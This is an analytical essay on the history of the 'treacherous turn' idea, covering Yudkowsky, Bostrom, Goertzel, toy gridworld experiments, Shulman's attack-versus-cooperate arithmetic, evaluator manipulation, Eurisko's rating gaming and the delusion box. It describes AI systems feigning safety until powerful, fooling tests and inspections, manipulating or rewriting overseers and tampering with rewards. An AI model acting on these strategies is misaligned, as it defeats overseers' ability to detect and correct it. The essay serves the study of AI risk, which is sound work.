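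Someone may have had the idea earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits the list's hundreds of discussions with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. But Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private. A reader replied that the archive he had found also included posts from 1996 and 1997. Either way, the first years are missing, so nobody can be sure who on the list first described an AI that pretends to be safe.

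Two messages from June 2002 show how Yudkowsky ranked the worry. He was answering questions about *Creating Friendly AI* on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. On June 17, he wrote that science fiction and the press often ask how people can know that AIs won't turn on them. He said his document incidentally offered some answers, but was meant to explain how to make sure "that it doesn't matter who the programmers are." He wanted a method that would lead any team, whatever its moral views, to the same good AI.

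In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be time to launch the AI, and perhaps past time, when its judgment about morality and about its own design "all appear to the programmers to be of transhuman competency." This is hard to reconcile with the flight recorder, because an AI feigning friendliness would try to create that appearance. He may have been assuming that the programmers had already ruled out deceit by other means, but he did not say so.

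Six days later, Yudkowsky sent the list an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. The programmer wants Aileen to treat a programmer's horror as a sign that something is wrong with its design. Aileen warns that this may not work, because if its foundations were faulty, they would override the rule and it would see itself as correct. They keep talking until they find a version of the rule that Aileen can accept.

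Aileen illustrates what Yudkowsky hoped for. It volunteers its weaknesses, and its programmers can repair them because it tells them the truth. He was tentatively willing to call his design "structurally inescapable," because if he could imagine something going wrong, the AI should also recognize it as wrong. But a deceptive AI could say everything Aileen says, and Yudkowsky had said a year earlier that a rogue AI capable of such a conversation would probably try to.

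His message to Hibbard in May 2003 is shorter but clearer than either of these, because it applies the idea to a specific proposal. The feigned friendliness now follows from the goal that Hibbard proposed to build in, rather than from an accident that changed a good AI's goals, as in 2001. The AI could therefore be deceptive even with every part working as designed.

### The 2010 paper

The institute's short summary of its case went further still and applied the idea to unsafe AIs in general. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave it two sentences in a section called "Indifference, Not Malice," just after arguing that many AIs will tend to maximize some goal. Their example was AIs developed under evolutionary pressure, which would rather spend resources on reproducing than on supporting humans.

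They added that such AIs might "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful," because being destroyed would prevent an AI from working toward its goals. They concluded that a broad range of designs may look safe at first but could still cause human extinction if people develop them as far as an intelligence explosion.

These two sentences contain almost all of the later idea. The AI hides its indifference to people from whoever could destroy it, and stops hiding it once they can't. This requires neither resentment nor an accident. The conclusion is that readers shouldn't take an AI's early good behavior as proof that its design is safe.

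The argument moves very fast, though. An AI has a reason to mimic benevolence only if it knows that people will destroy it for behaving otherwise, and it can succeed only if it knows what benevolence looks like to them. The paper gives no grounds for thinking that a broad range of designs would meet these conditions while still weak. It also leaves out the possibility of a deal, which Yudkowsky had considered in 2001. (Carl Shulman, one of the authors, gave the subject a paper of his own that year.)

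The two sentences of the warning explain why people wouldn't notice the problem in an early version and fix it. The paper's conclusion doesn't depend mainly on them. An AI that takes the resources people need would be just as deadly without pretending to be safe, if it grew too quickly for anyone to respond, and the paper argues separately that it might grow that quickly.

Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended research into how to tell what an AI is trying to do by examining the AI itself. Their example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell by looking inside it that it would beat him, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Such a method suits the warning because it would work on an AI that behaves well only for show, whereas watching the AI's behavior would not. But they recommended it for a different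 reason, which was that an AI may make a million changes to its own code in a row, and none of them can be allowed to have catastrophic effects.

### Hiding from slower minds

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) had already described deceit from the deceivers' point of view. In a world where the average IQ is 140, astronomers notice stars changing in brightness, one after another, in a pattern timed to be seen from Earth. People work out that the pattern is a message and that their universe is a simulation. The beings running it are powerful but not very intelligent, and they think so slowly that people wait many years for each new piece of the message.

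The people decide to get out. They pretend to be stupid so that the aliens won't realize what they have made. Once they can reply, they ask innocent-sounding questions, learn how the aliens think and persuade them to grant access to their internet. Then they trick one alien into mixing some chemicals that arrive in the mail, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

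The story cleverly makes Yudkowsky's old point about motives by having readers sympathize with the deceivers. The people have no grudge against the aliens but don't want to leave their future to someone powerful and foolish. Most of the story, though, is about how much a fast, intelligent mind could learn from very little data, and the hiding comes only toward the end.

The story is also an extreme case. Half a billion years in three days means that the people think about 60 billion times faster than the beings they are fooling, so their success is not surprising. The story therefore gives little reason to expect successful deceit from an AI that is about as capable as its programmers, or only a little more capable.

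Rob Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) responds to the objection that a superintelligence would surely understand what people want from it. Bensinger argues, much as Yudkowsky did in his answer to Hibbard, that understanding a wish does not create a desire to grant it.

The essay's argument also applies to deceptive compliance, although concealment is not its subject. If a superintelligence would know what people meant, as critics say, it would also have the knowledge it needs to deceive them. An AI that knows what its overseers hope to see can show it to them for as long as this is useful to the AI. Like the story, the essay is about a superintelligence, so it doesn't establish what a weaker system could do.

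### How well an AI could hide, and how soon

None of these texts argues for a particular level of ability at which an AI could begin to deceive successfully. In 2001 Yudkowsky attributed the strategy to an AI with humanlike intelligence, without asking how well such an AI would carry it out. The 2010 paper gives no minimum level of ability.

To follow Yudkowsky's rule against concealment, an AI would have to represent its programmers and their beliefs, including their beliefs about the AI. It would also have to understand how its visible actions change those beliefs. He listed these as requirements for an honest AI, but a dishonest one needs all of them too. A program that lacks them may have terrible goals, but it cannot hide them on purpose. He did not estimate when an AI would have these abilities, or how much more it would need to fool people reliably.

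The chance of catching a deceptive AI depends heavily on whether it acquires the motive or the skill first. If it wants to hide before it is any good at hiding, its first attempts will be clumsy and its overseers will have a chance to catch them. The poor man's flight recorder depends on this order, because the AI has to write down its intention before it knows how to disguise it. But an AI might first become good at predicting people through its ordinary work and only later acquire a reason to deceive them, in which case there may be no clumsy attempts. In the Nightmare Scenario the skill comes first, but Yudkowsky did not argue that this order was more likely.

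A deceit is also harder to keep up the longer it has to last. If an AI has a 1% chance each day of giving itself away, and the days are independent, it has about a 90% chance of going undetected for ten days but less than a 3% chance of going undetected for a year. To have a 96% chance of lasting the year, it would need to cut the daily risk to about 1 in 10,000.

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence was the most likely outcome, and he advised designers to assume that it would take weeks or hours. An AI that was a mediocre liar might deceive people for that long. If the rise took years, the AI would have to lie very well while it was still weak enough for people to shut it down, and nobody had yet argued that such a weak AI would lie that well.

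## Bostrom's treacherous turn, premise by premise

In 2014 Bostrom gave deceptive compliance a name and made it part of his main argument. He introduced it with a story about how sensible people might come to trust a dangerous AI.

### How good results lead to disaster

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, starts with a scenario in which weak AI systems fail visibly. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame poor judgment by the AIs in control. Some people call for tighter regulation, and others want smarter systems with more common sense. As the systems get smarter, cars have fewer accidents and military robots hit fewer bystanders. People conclude from this data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

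Then a research group gets promising results with a seed AI, one that can improve itself. The researchers test it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who objects is by now in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were repeatedly wrong, whole industries depend on the technology, and prestigious scientists have built careers on it. After some final adjustments, the test results are as good as they could be. The researchers let the AI out, and the story ends with humanity heading for its doom.

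These researchers run the tests that a responsible team would run, and the trend they rely on is real, but they wrongly assume that it continues. Greater intelligence reduces accidents in a weak AI, but it eventually also enables an AI with the wrong goal to defeat people.

Bostrom called this reversal the treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to remake the world to suit its goals. The book's full definition includes that the AI "forms a singleton," which *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) explains as taking over the world.

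Bostrom's story includes visible failures as well as a hidden one. The visible failures come early, from systems too weak to do much harm, and engineers fix them. After that, he expected behavior to keep improving until the disaster. Someone who accepted his story in 2014 would therefore have predicted a long run of increasingly well-behaved AI, whether or not it ended in catastrophe.

### Three routes to a turn

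The simplest way a treacherous turn could happen is through deceptive compliance, but Bostrom warned against interpreting the idea too narrowly and described two other ways.

An AI might not care about surviving if it concludes that, after shutting it down, its programmers will build another AI with a somewhat different design but a similar utility function. The new AI would then pursue its goal in its place. The first AI might even malfunction on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way. The engineers who examined the failure would believe they had learned something valuable about AI, and would trust their next system more.

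In this case the overseers do find a flaw, but the AI chose which one they would find. That is unsettling because a record of finding and fixing problems is usually a good reason to trust a team. The strategy also demands a lot of the AI, which must predict both the goals of a system nobody has designed yet and the lesson engineers will draw from a failure. Bostrom used the example mainly to argue that nobody should expect to foresee every strategy.

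An AI can also make a treacherous turn without first deceiving anyone. Suppose its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the way people intended, so it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and makes money. The more capable it gets, the happier the sponsor is. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that it could achieve its goal more fully and reliably by putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

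The AI's next step depends on how strong it already is. If it has a decisive strategic advantage, it implants the electrodes, and it had nothing to hide before then. This is a context-change failure, like the tiny smiling faces. If people can still stop it, it may hide the idea and practice deceptive compliance until they can't.

Bostrom called both of these cases treacherous turns. Yudkowsky's Arbital page uses the term more narrowly, for an AI that already expects its plan to end badly for people. The difference matters because objections about how well an AI could lie don't apply to the case where the AI has nothing to lie about.

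### What the argument assumes

Bostrom didn't number his premises, but the version with deceit depends on four claims:

- The AI has a goal that conflicts with what its overseers want.
- It knows that they will correct it or shut it down if they find out.
- It can act like a safe AI well enough to convince them.
- It later becomes so strong that they cannot stop it.

If all these premises hold, a dangerous AI behaves well for as long as anyone can correct it, so good behavior during that time is poor evidence of safety. Yudkowsky and colleagues had made much the same point in two sentences in 2010. Ben Goertzel, in his review *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), thought that all the book's big ideas had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing.

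Bostrom's book depends on the idea far more than the earlier texts do. The legal scholar Danaher explains where it fits in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, could have almost any goal, and would probably want resources that people need. The obvious reply is that its makers should keep it in a box, test it repeatedly, and release it only if it behaves benevolently. If this worked, a careful team would have much less to fear. Bostrom answers with the treacherous turn, which, as Danaher notes, he uses several more times in chapters 8 and 9 against proposals for controlling an AI. Bostrom also doubted that every serious project would think of it.

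Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the warning, which was the hardest criterion for the earlier texts to meet. Without the warning, he would have little to say to people who think testing would be enough. Danaher read the book this way in 2015, long before the behavior of later systems gave anyone a motive to reinterpret it.

### Could an AI pass every test and still have a bad goal?

Some critics thought that an AI with a badly wrong goal would have failed long before anyone considered releasing it. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel quotes an argument of this kind by Richard Loosemore. It concerns an AI that is told to maximize human happiness and puts everyone on dopamine drips, although it knows that nobody meant this. Loosemore asks why the same AI didn't ignore what people meant all along. When a programmer asked it to put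 a red block on a green block, it should have written a sonnet. It could then have explained that it knew sonnets had nothing to do with blocks, but that its planning module had preferred one. On this argument, such an AI would fail its first tests and be too incompetent to threaten anybody.

This is a good objection to an AI that understands its instructions and then acts on some random misreading of them, but it doesn't work against Bostrom's example. His AI competently pursues one goal throughout, which is to make its sponsor happy. It stacks the blocks correctly because that pleases the sponsor, and it later turns to electrodes because they please the sponsor more.

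Goertzel said he didn't fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, but it led him to an idea of his own, the Value Learning Thesis. It concerns a system that grows from below human intelligence to roughly the human level while people teach it human values thoroughly and consistently, in real situations as well as in the abstract. The system has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel thought it would very likely come to hold those values sincerely, because with limited resources, having human values is much easier than faking them. He compared this to how people living in a foreign culture often adopt its ways in earnest.

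He also pointed to mirror neurons, brain cells that he thought help people understand others by reusing the mental machinery they use to run themselves. This saves effort and works best for someone who shares the values of the people around them. In the later journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel still called the thesis far from proven but considered it more solid than the theses behind Bostrom's argument.

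Goertzel is probably right that pretending takes extra computation, and an AI with no computing power to spare might not be able to do it. But the extra computation may be small. An AI that works for people has to learn what they want anyway. To fake good values, it only has to conclude that giving people what they want is the best policy for now. And if human values are as complicated as Goertzel says, they may also be hard to acquire. A learning system might arrive at a simple goal and a good understanding of people more easily than at the full set of human values.

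Goertzel limited the thesis to systems at or below the human level. He offered a separate one for superintelligence, under which values would change a great deal, but much as they would among people who kept improving themselves. In Bostrom's story, the AI's goal must already be wrong when people test it, so Bostrom still has to answer the objection for systems of about human intelligence, where Goertzel's argument is most plausible.

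### The sordid stumble

Goertzel also doubted that a young AI could hide a bad goal. In the IEET essay he wrote that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated." He thought the people watching would be smarter than the AI and in control of it, so they would see through its lies.

Baum and colleagues named this view the *sordid stumble*. On this view, an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can deceive people about them. It will probably do something objectionable before it has even learned that people object, let alone how to fake better behavior. Its overseers will then reprogram it or shut it down.

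The remark predates 2016, the year usually given for it, including in *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum. Goertzel's essay describes his review of Bostrom as forthcoming, and the review came out at the end of 2015. So people were already arguing before 2016 about whether a dangerous AI would fail visibly or invisibly.

Baum and colleagues sided with Goertzel on this point, giving the stumble a weight of 0.9 and the treacherous turn 0.1. They reasoned that AIs could already learn complex tasks such as recognizing faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They also expected a bad AI to reveal that it was bad long before it could deceive anyone, leaving plenty of time to respond. The comparison with face recognition is weak, though, because nobody trains a face recognizer to talk to people or predict what they will think. Its failure to deceive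 people isn't evidence about systems that do learn those things.

The choice also makes only a modest difference in their risk model. They put the chance that people fail to contain the AI at 60% if Bostrom is right and 50% if Goertzel is. These estimates are close because containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the AI improves. Their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is about 25%, and giving Bostrom's view full weight on this question would raise it to about 30%. They had low confidence in all these figures and offered them mainly as an illustration.

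Their more lasting point is that an AI's success at deceiving people depends on how closely they look as well as on its skill. In Bostrom's story, the researchers have worked toward this moment for most of their careers and want to believe the results, which makes them easier to deceive.

The Alignment Forum page replies more directly to Goertzel. It suggests that stumbles are less likely if many different tasks reward an AI for general capability while few reward it for having exactly the goals that people have. Its abilities would then develop faster than good values, and it could become a competent deceiver fairly early. This is plausible, but general ability might still develop slowly enough for people to catch a few unconvincing lies first.

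The stumble can also happen only if the AI goes through a period when it has a bad plan and is poor at hiding it. The AI that aims to make its sponsor happy may never go through one, because it has no plan to hide until it thinks of the electrodes, and by then it may be very capable. Even if Goertzel is right about clumsy liars, overseers would have no early warning from an AI like this.

### Toy models

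An AI could also become good at hiding things before it had anything important to hide. Stuart Armstrong (2016) described how in *A toy model of the treacherous turn*, which appeared in January 2016, a few weeks after the period this report covers. Jaan Tallinn had suggested building toy models of AI arguments so that people could analyze them without loaded words such as "consciousness." Armstrong built his model using characters from a *Legend of Zelda* video game.

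An AI called L tries to get hearts. A shopkeeper called S, who represents the human overseers, wants crystals, and uses a machine to give L hearts whenever L drops a crystal into a hole. L could get more hearts by working the machine itself, so S puts a wall of ice around himself and the machine. He also has a button that kills L and resets it. But some of the crystals are also behind ice. L needs a bow to reach them, and the bow can also kill S.

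Before S took precautions, a misbehaving L would have walked over to the machine, but now it has to kill S first. Armstrong observed that more precautions make misbehavior harder but also make its consequences worse.

In such a simple world S can protect himself with a rule, such as never letting L bring the bow within range. Armstrong thought no such rule would be available in a world as complicated as ours, because S couldn't tell in advance which of L's many possible actions would work as weapons.

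He then imagined that S keeps copying the versions of L that please him, with random changes. Some versions discover that a little rudeness toward other agents gets crystals faster. The rudeness is harmless, but S takes it for a sign of trouble and resets any version he catches being rude. Polite versions get less done. The most successful versions are rude in ways S can't detect, so S unintentionally selects for concealment. Once L has mechanisms for hiding small things, it can use them to hide a dangerous goal, even if it had no motive to deceive at the start.

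This is a neat answer to Goertzel, because the first lies are small and easy to keep up. But Armstrong's ending depends on seven assumptions, some of them large, such as that pressure toward small deceptions leads to deep ones and that L eventually gains enough power to overthrow S. The model describes a path to a treacherous turn but doesn't show how likely an AI is to follow it.

Goertzel had suggested in his review that researchers could study AIs well below human intelligence to see under what conditions they turn on their makers. Michaël Trazzi tried this in *A gym gridworld environment for the treacherous turn*, a playable version of Armstrong's world. L earns 1 point for a heart, loses 10 for shooting at the shopkeeper and failing to kill him, and loses 100 for trying the machine while he is alive. Each game lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, an arrow kills the shopkeeper half the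 time, so L loses an average of 5 points per shot. After that, L has a bow that always kills. By the end of 2,000 games, L had learned to deliver crystals in the first half of a game and kill the shopkeeper in the second.

Trazzi acknowledged that L had neither modeled the shopkeeper nor concealed anything, although its behavior looks just like a treacherous turn. L had learned from the penalties, over many games, when shooting was worthwhile. A commenter objected that this was what Goertzel had predicted. L misbehaved openly while it was weak, and anyone watching the early games would have noticed. In Bostrom's version, the AI has to work out what an attack would bring before it tries one. A defender of the demonstration replied that the first 1,999 games could represent L's internal planning. That is a fair reading of the demonstration as an illustration, though L did no such planning.

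Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) found that this kind of agent had memorized a single sequence of moves and failed catastrophically if its starting position changed. They then trained neural networks, which can cope with more variety. They randomized the layout and, once L had the perfect bow, rewarded killing the shopkeeper more than delivering crystals. The turn still didn't appear. Once a network learned to deliver crystals, it stopped exploring and never found the more rewarding option.

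Ashcraft and colleagues got the behavior only by deliberately training for it, and they made clear that it was not a true treacherous turn. Half of the practice worlds never gave L the perfect bow and rewarded it only for crystals. The other half gave it the bow immediately and rewarded it only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. When one of the resulting networks received the bow partway through a game, it was loyal at first and then treacherous, as intended, 88% of the time.

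None of these programs could represent an overseer's beliefs or foresee being shut down, so Trazzi's result and the neural networks' failure to turn both provide very little evidence about how an AI with those abilities would behave.

### Whether an attack is worth it

An AI that hides a conflicting goal well might still prefer peace. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. He argued that a lower chance of winning also weakens the motive to fight, because the AI will compare what it expects from attacking with what it expects from cooperating.

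Suppose the AI values a successful attack at 1, a failed one at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 0.3. If its chance of success is *p*, an attack is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

It therefore attacks only when *p* is above 0.3. An AI with a 10% chance of winning does better by cooperating, even if it is completely indifferent to people.

Shulman suggested that if nobody can make AIs robustly safe, people could still make peace more attractive to them. One way is to build AIs whose wants are easy to satisfy. An AI that needs only a modest supply of computing power might value cooperation at 0.95, and would fight only if it were almost certain to win. People could also commit themselves to giving a potentially threatening AI more of what it wants, but the commitment has to be credible. If a deal is worth 0.9 to an AI when people honor it and nothing when they don't, an AI that thinks the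 two outcomes equally likely will value the deal at only 0.45.

This is a serious qualification to Bostrom's argument, but it mostly affects when the AI turns. At a 10% chance of success, the AI in the example behaves as a safe one would, so overseers learn nothing from watching it. The AI may not even be pretending. *Treacherous Turn* lists trade as a separate reason for early cooperation, one that requires no skill at deception. A weak agent deals fairly with others because that is the best it can do, and stops when it can take what it wants by force.

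A patient AI may also hold back after its chances pass the threshold. Suppose its chance of success is 0.4 now and will be 0.9 in a year, but there is a 20% risk that people replace it before then, an outcome it values at 0. Attacking now is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it waits and keeps behaving well. If the risk of replacement is 60%, waiting is worth only 0.36, so it attacks at once, though it will probably fail.

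A failed attack would give overseers about as clear a warning as they could get. The version of Bostrom's story in which they get no such warning is therefore most plausible when the AI expects to stay in place or to become strong very soon. An AI that expects its makers to replace it within a few months has more reason to risk an early attack.

Shulman's proposal might also give an AI less reason to hide its goal. Bostrom's AI hides its goal because people would stop it if they found out. If they had credibly promised to bargain with an AI that admits to a conflicting goal, the AI might do better by admitting to it. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 document that offered its programmers a deal did admit to such a goal.

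### What a passed test is worth

Testing can lose much of its value even if overseers aren't sure that AIs can deceive them. Suppose an AI may be safe, concealing (it has a bad goal and hides it) or clumsy (it has a bad goal and tends to give itself away). The overseers start with a probability for each kind and multiply it by the chance that an AI of that kind would pass a test. They then divide each product by the sum of all three, 0.741, to get the probability of each kind given that the AI passed.

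| Kind of AI | Probability before | Chance of passing | Product | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.53 |
| Concealing | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.38 |
| Clumsy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.08 |

The pass raises the probability of safety from 40% to about 53%, but nearly all of the gain comes from a clumsy AI becoming less likely. The odds that the AI is safe rather than concealing rise only from 1.33 to 1.39. If concealing AIs passed as often as safe ones, no number of passes could raise the probability of safety above 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

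The test is still well worth running, because a failure would cut the probability that the AI is safe to under 2%. Someone who accepts the treacherous turn argument still has reason to run tests, but should be less reassured when an AI passes them.

The result depends heavily on how common concealing AIs are to begin with. If the overseers apply Baum and colleagues' nine-to-one weighting to the unsafe AIs, the starting probabilities become 0.54 for clumsy and 0.06 for concealing. One pass now raises the probability of safety to 71%, and tests that caught every clumsy AI would raise it to about 87%. Goertzel's main complaint in his review was about this starting point. He granted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to expect one, and he accused Bostrom of blurring the difference between a possible disaster and a likely one.

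Danaher worried instead that no amount of evidence might satisfy someone who argues like Bostrom. He compared the argument to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Many philosophers hold that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Yet some suffering seems pointless, such as that of a deer that burns unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists answer that people know too little to conclude that it is pointless, because God may have reasons beyond their understanding.

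In both cases, Danaher argued, someone appeals to a far superior mind to block an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are. An AI that seems benevolent in every test may be pursuing a longer-term plan than people can follow. Danaher sympathized with the case for AI risk and wanted to improve it. He thought the consequences might be so damaging to ordinary reasoning that they count against Bostrom's position, or they might give people one more reason to fear building such a machine.

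Bostrom's argument weakens only evidence that a concealing AI could produce as easily as a safe one, so the comparison with sceptical theism is less damaging than it seems. Suppose the overseers can also inspect the AI's internal workings, a kind of check that sceptical theists don't offer. If a safe AI passes this inspection 90% of the time and a dangerous one of either kind passes 30% of the time, an AI that passes both the original test and the inspection has about a 77% probability of being safe. The inspection raises the odds of safe against concealing from 1.39 to 4.17.

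But Danaher was right that Bostrom didn't say what evidence would be enough. Danaher also pointed to a passage where Bostrom considers an AI that hides how capable it has become and might even change its own source code to fool its testers. An AI that could do this would pass the inspection about as often as a safe one, so the odds would go back to 1.39.

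## Overseers who are misled, altered or replaced

An AI that changes its own code to pass an inspection interferes with what its overseers examine. It could also interfere with the overseers themselves or with their verdict. Early writers described four main forms of this evaluator manipulation.

Suppose an AI writes software for a company and earns a reward whenever a reviewer marks its work as sound. It could influence who gets the job of reviewer, persuade the reviewer that faulty software is sound, or change him so that the faults no longer bother him. It could also alter the mark directly in the company's database. With evaluator manipulation, the software may be faulty from the first day and still get good marks, whereas with deceptive compliance it would be sound until nobody could stop the AI.

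### Choosing and persuading the judges

Good gave the problem of control half a sentence in 1965 and returned to it in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), where he answered people who thought they could always switch off an ultraintelligent machine's power. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, he wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggesting high pay for them and selecting older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace the operators with robots, ridicule its opponents, and later imprison or execute those opponents if necessary. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation," as they do with politicians.

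In the early steps of Good's story, the machine gives advice about staffing and people take it, so it doesn't need to lie or break in. The operators can still reach the switch, but they are comfortable and have little reason to use it. The failure is hidden at first, but the last steps are much easier to notice.

The passage describes a machine that people already consult about appointments, so it implies little about a system in a laboratory. It is also a small part of a broad survey, which sorts computers into thirteen generations and discusses a computerized scheme for peace. But Good cared about the danger. He wanted an association to study it and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

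Vinge made a related point in 1993 about locking up a superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that speed, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge wrote that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

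The prisoner's advice might help its masters, who could check that the advice does what they asked and still miss the one consequence that matters to the prisoner. This makes Vinge's prisoner closer than Good's machine to an AI whose ordinary work misleads a reviewer. But Vinge's argument relies heavily on the difference in speed between the prisoner and its masters, and he used it to show that confinement is impractical. He did not discuss what overseers could learn from testing.

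### Changing the judges

In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines must serve people and guard them from harm. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, they interfere with every part of human life and lobotomize anyone who resists. The lobotomies remove objections so crudely that any outsider would see something had gone wrong.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives a subtler example, a flawed safety measure that would reward an AI for rewriting its programmers' brains. Programmers joke about an instruction called "Do What I Mean," which would make a computer follow their intentions and ignore their mistakes. Yudkowsky imagined someone trying to build this into an AI by having it maximize the programmer's satisfaction with its code. He did not say that the AI would certainly rewrite brains to do so.

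As with Bostrom's sponsor and the electrodes, the programmers would see a good record while the AI was weak. Once the AI had changed them, they would sincerely report that all was well. The people with the authority to correct the AI would not recognize the outcome as a disaster, though a stranger might.

The mechanism in this example is clear, but Yudkowsky describes it in only a few sentences, and his main argument doesn't depend on it. It also requires an AI that can rewrite brains. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey he finished in 2013, includes milder versions. He wrote that machines might increase their rewards by manipulating their human masters psychologically as well as physically, a point he credited to the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. For instance, a machine rewarded for making people happy could make them content with the world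 as it is instead of improving it.

### Counterfeit utility

An AI may not need to influence anybody if it can change the signal that measures its performance. Omohundro called the result "counterfeit utility," by analogy with money. Banknotes are supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter gets the notes without providing either.

Yampolskiy's survey takes several human examples from Omohundro, including students who bribe teachers or break into school computers to change their grades. The survey adds that when schools tied teachers' salaries to test results, some teachers joined in the cheating. Nobody had to deceive these teachers, because they had the same incentive to raise scores as the students they judged.

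Omohundro expected a well-designed AI to guard against counterfeits. The chess robot raises its own count of wins only because the count is its goal. In his talk, Omohundro said that designers avoid this problem by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can foresee that changing the count would lead it to stop playing, so it leaves the count alone and protects it from tampering.

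This is a good argument about the AI's own measure of success, but it is less reassuring for overseers than it seems. A robot with the wrong goal about the world would protect its measure just as carefully, and could still mislead its overseers.

Yampolskiy gives two real cases, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. Lenat would leave it running overnight and sometimes find, as soon as he arrived at work, that it had shut itself off. Its rules had come to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing.

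The other failure was harder to see. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to good results. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers. It earned a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for every good result. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have thought it was one of the best rules in the system.

Eurisko had no model of anyone judging it, so the case shows that a program can corrupt its ratings without being superintelligent or wanting to deceive. Lenat solved this by keeping the code that assigned the ratings separate from the code that Eurisko could change. Yampolskiy thought such protection would probably work for early systems and backfire with superintelligent ones, which might break through it or pressure the designers.

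### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gave the first detailed formal analysis of what different agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. It based the agents on Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No real computer could run AIXI, but it allows exact arguments about what an agent with a given goal would choose.

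Normally an agent acts and the environment sends back an observation. Ring and Orseau put a *delusion box* in between. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program *d* for the box. If the environment sends the observation *e*, the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*e*)

At the start, *d* leaves everything unchanged. Later the agent can choose a program that ignores *e* and, for example, always reports a perfect reward. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent.

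| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Yes | It can set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes | It can often produce those observations faster than it can reach the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Yes | It can send itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
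| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently | The box blocks what it could learn about the real environment |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent thinks it has a delusion box with probability *P*, the maximum reward is 1, and it expects to earn *r* per step without using the box. Using the box is then worth at least *P*. Doing without it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world that has no box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

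*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

This threshold is about 67% if honest work earns 0.5 and about 91% if it earns 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but only the maximum reward prevents it.

The goal-seeking agent can switch even sooner. It values success half as much for each step it has to wait. If it can fake success in 3 steps and really succeed in 10, it will use the box by the time *P* exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128 (about 0.8%).

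Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because they did not have rigorous proofs for all of them. The main idea predated their work. According to the reference page *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward.

An agent that gives itself a perfect reward has no further reason to do anything useful, so its owner would probably notice. But Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified version, the best strategy for the reinforcement-learning agent is the same as for an agent that cares only about preserving its code. It already has the maximum reward, so all it can do is stop anything from taking that away. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeking agent might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to make itself safe before using the delusion box.

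This model has no overseers. In practice, people who can rewrite an agent's code are an obvious threat to its rewards, and the agent might keep working for them so that they leave it alone. Tampering with reward would then lead to deceptive compliance. Ring and Orseau did not make this natural extension of their argument.

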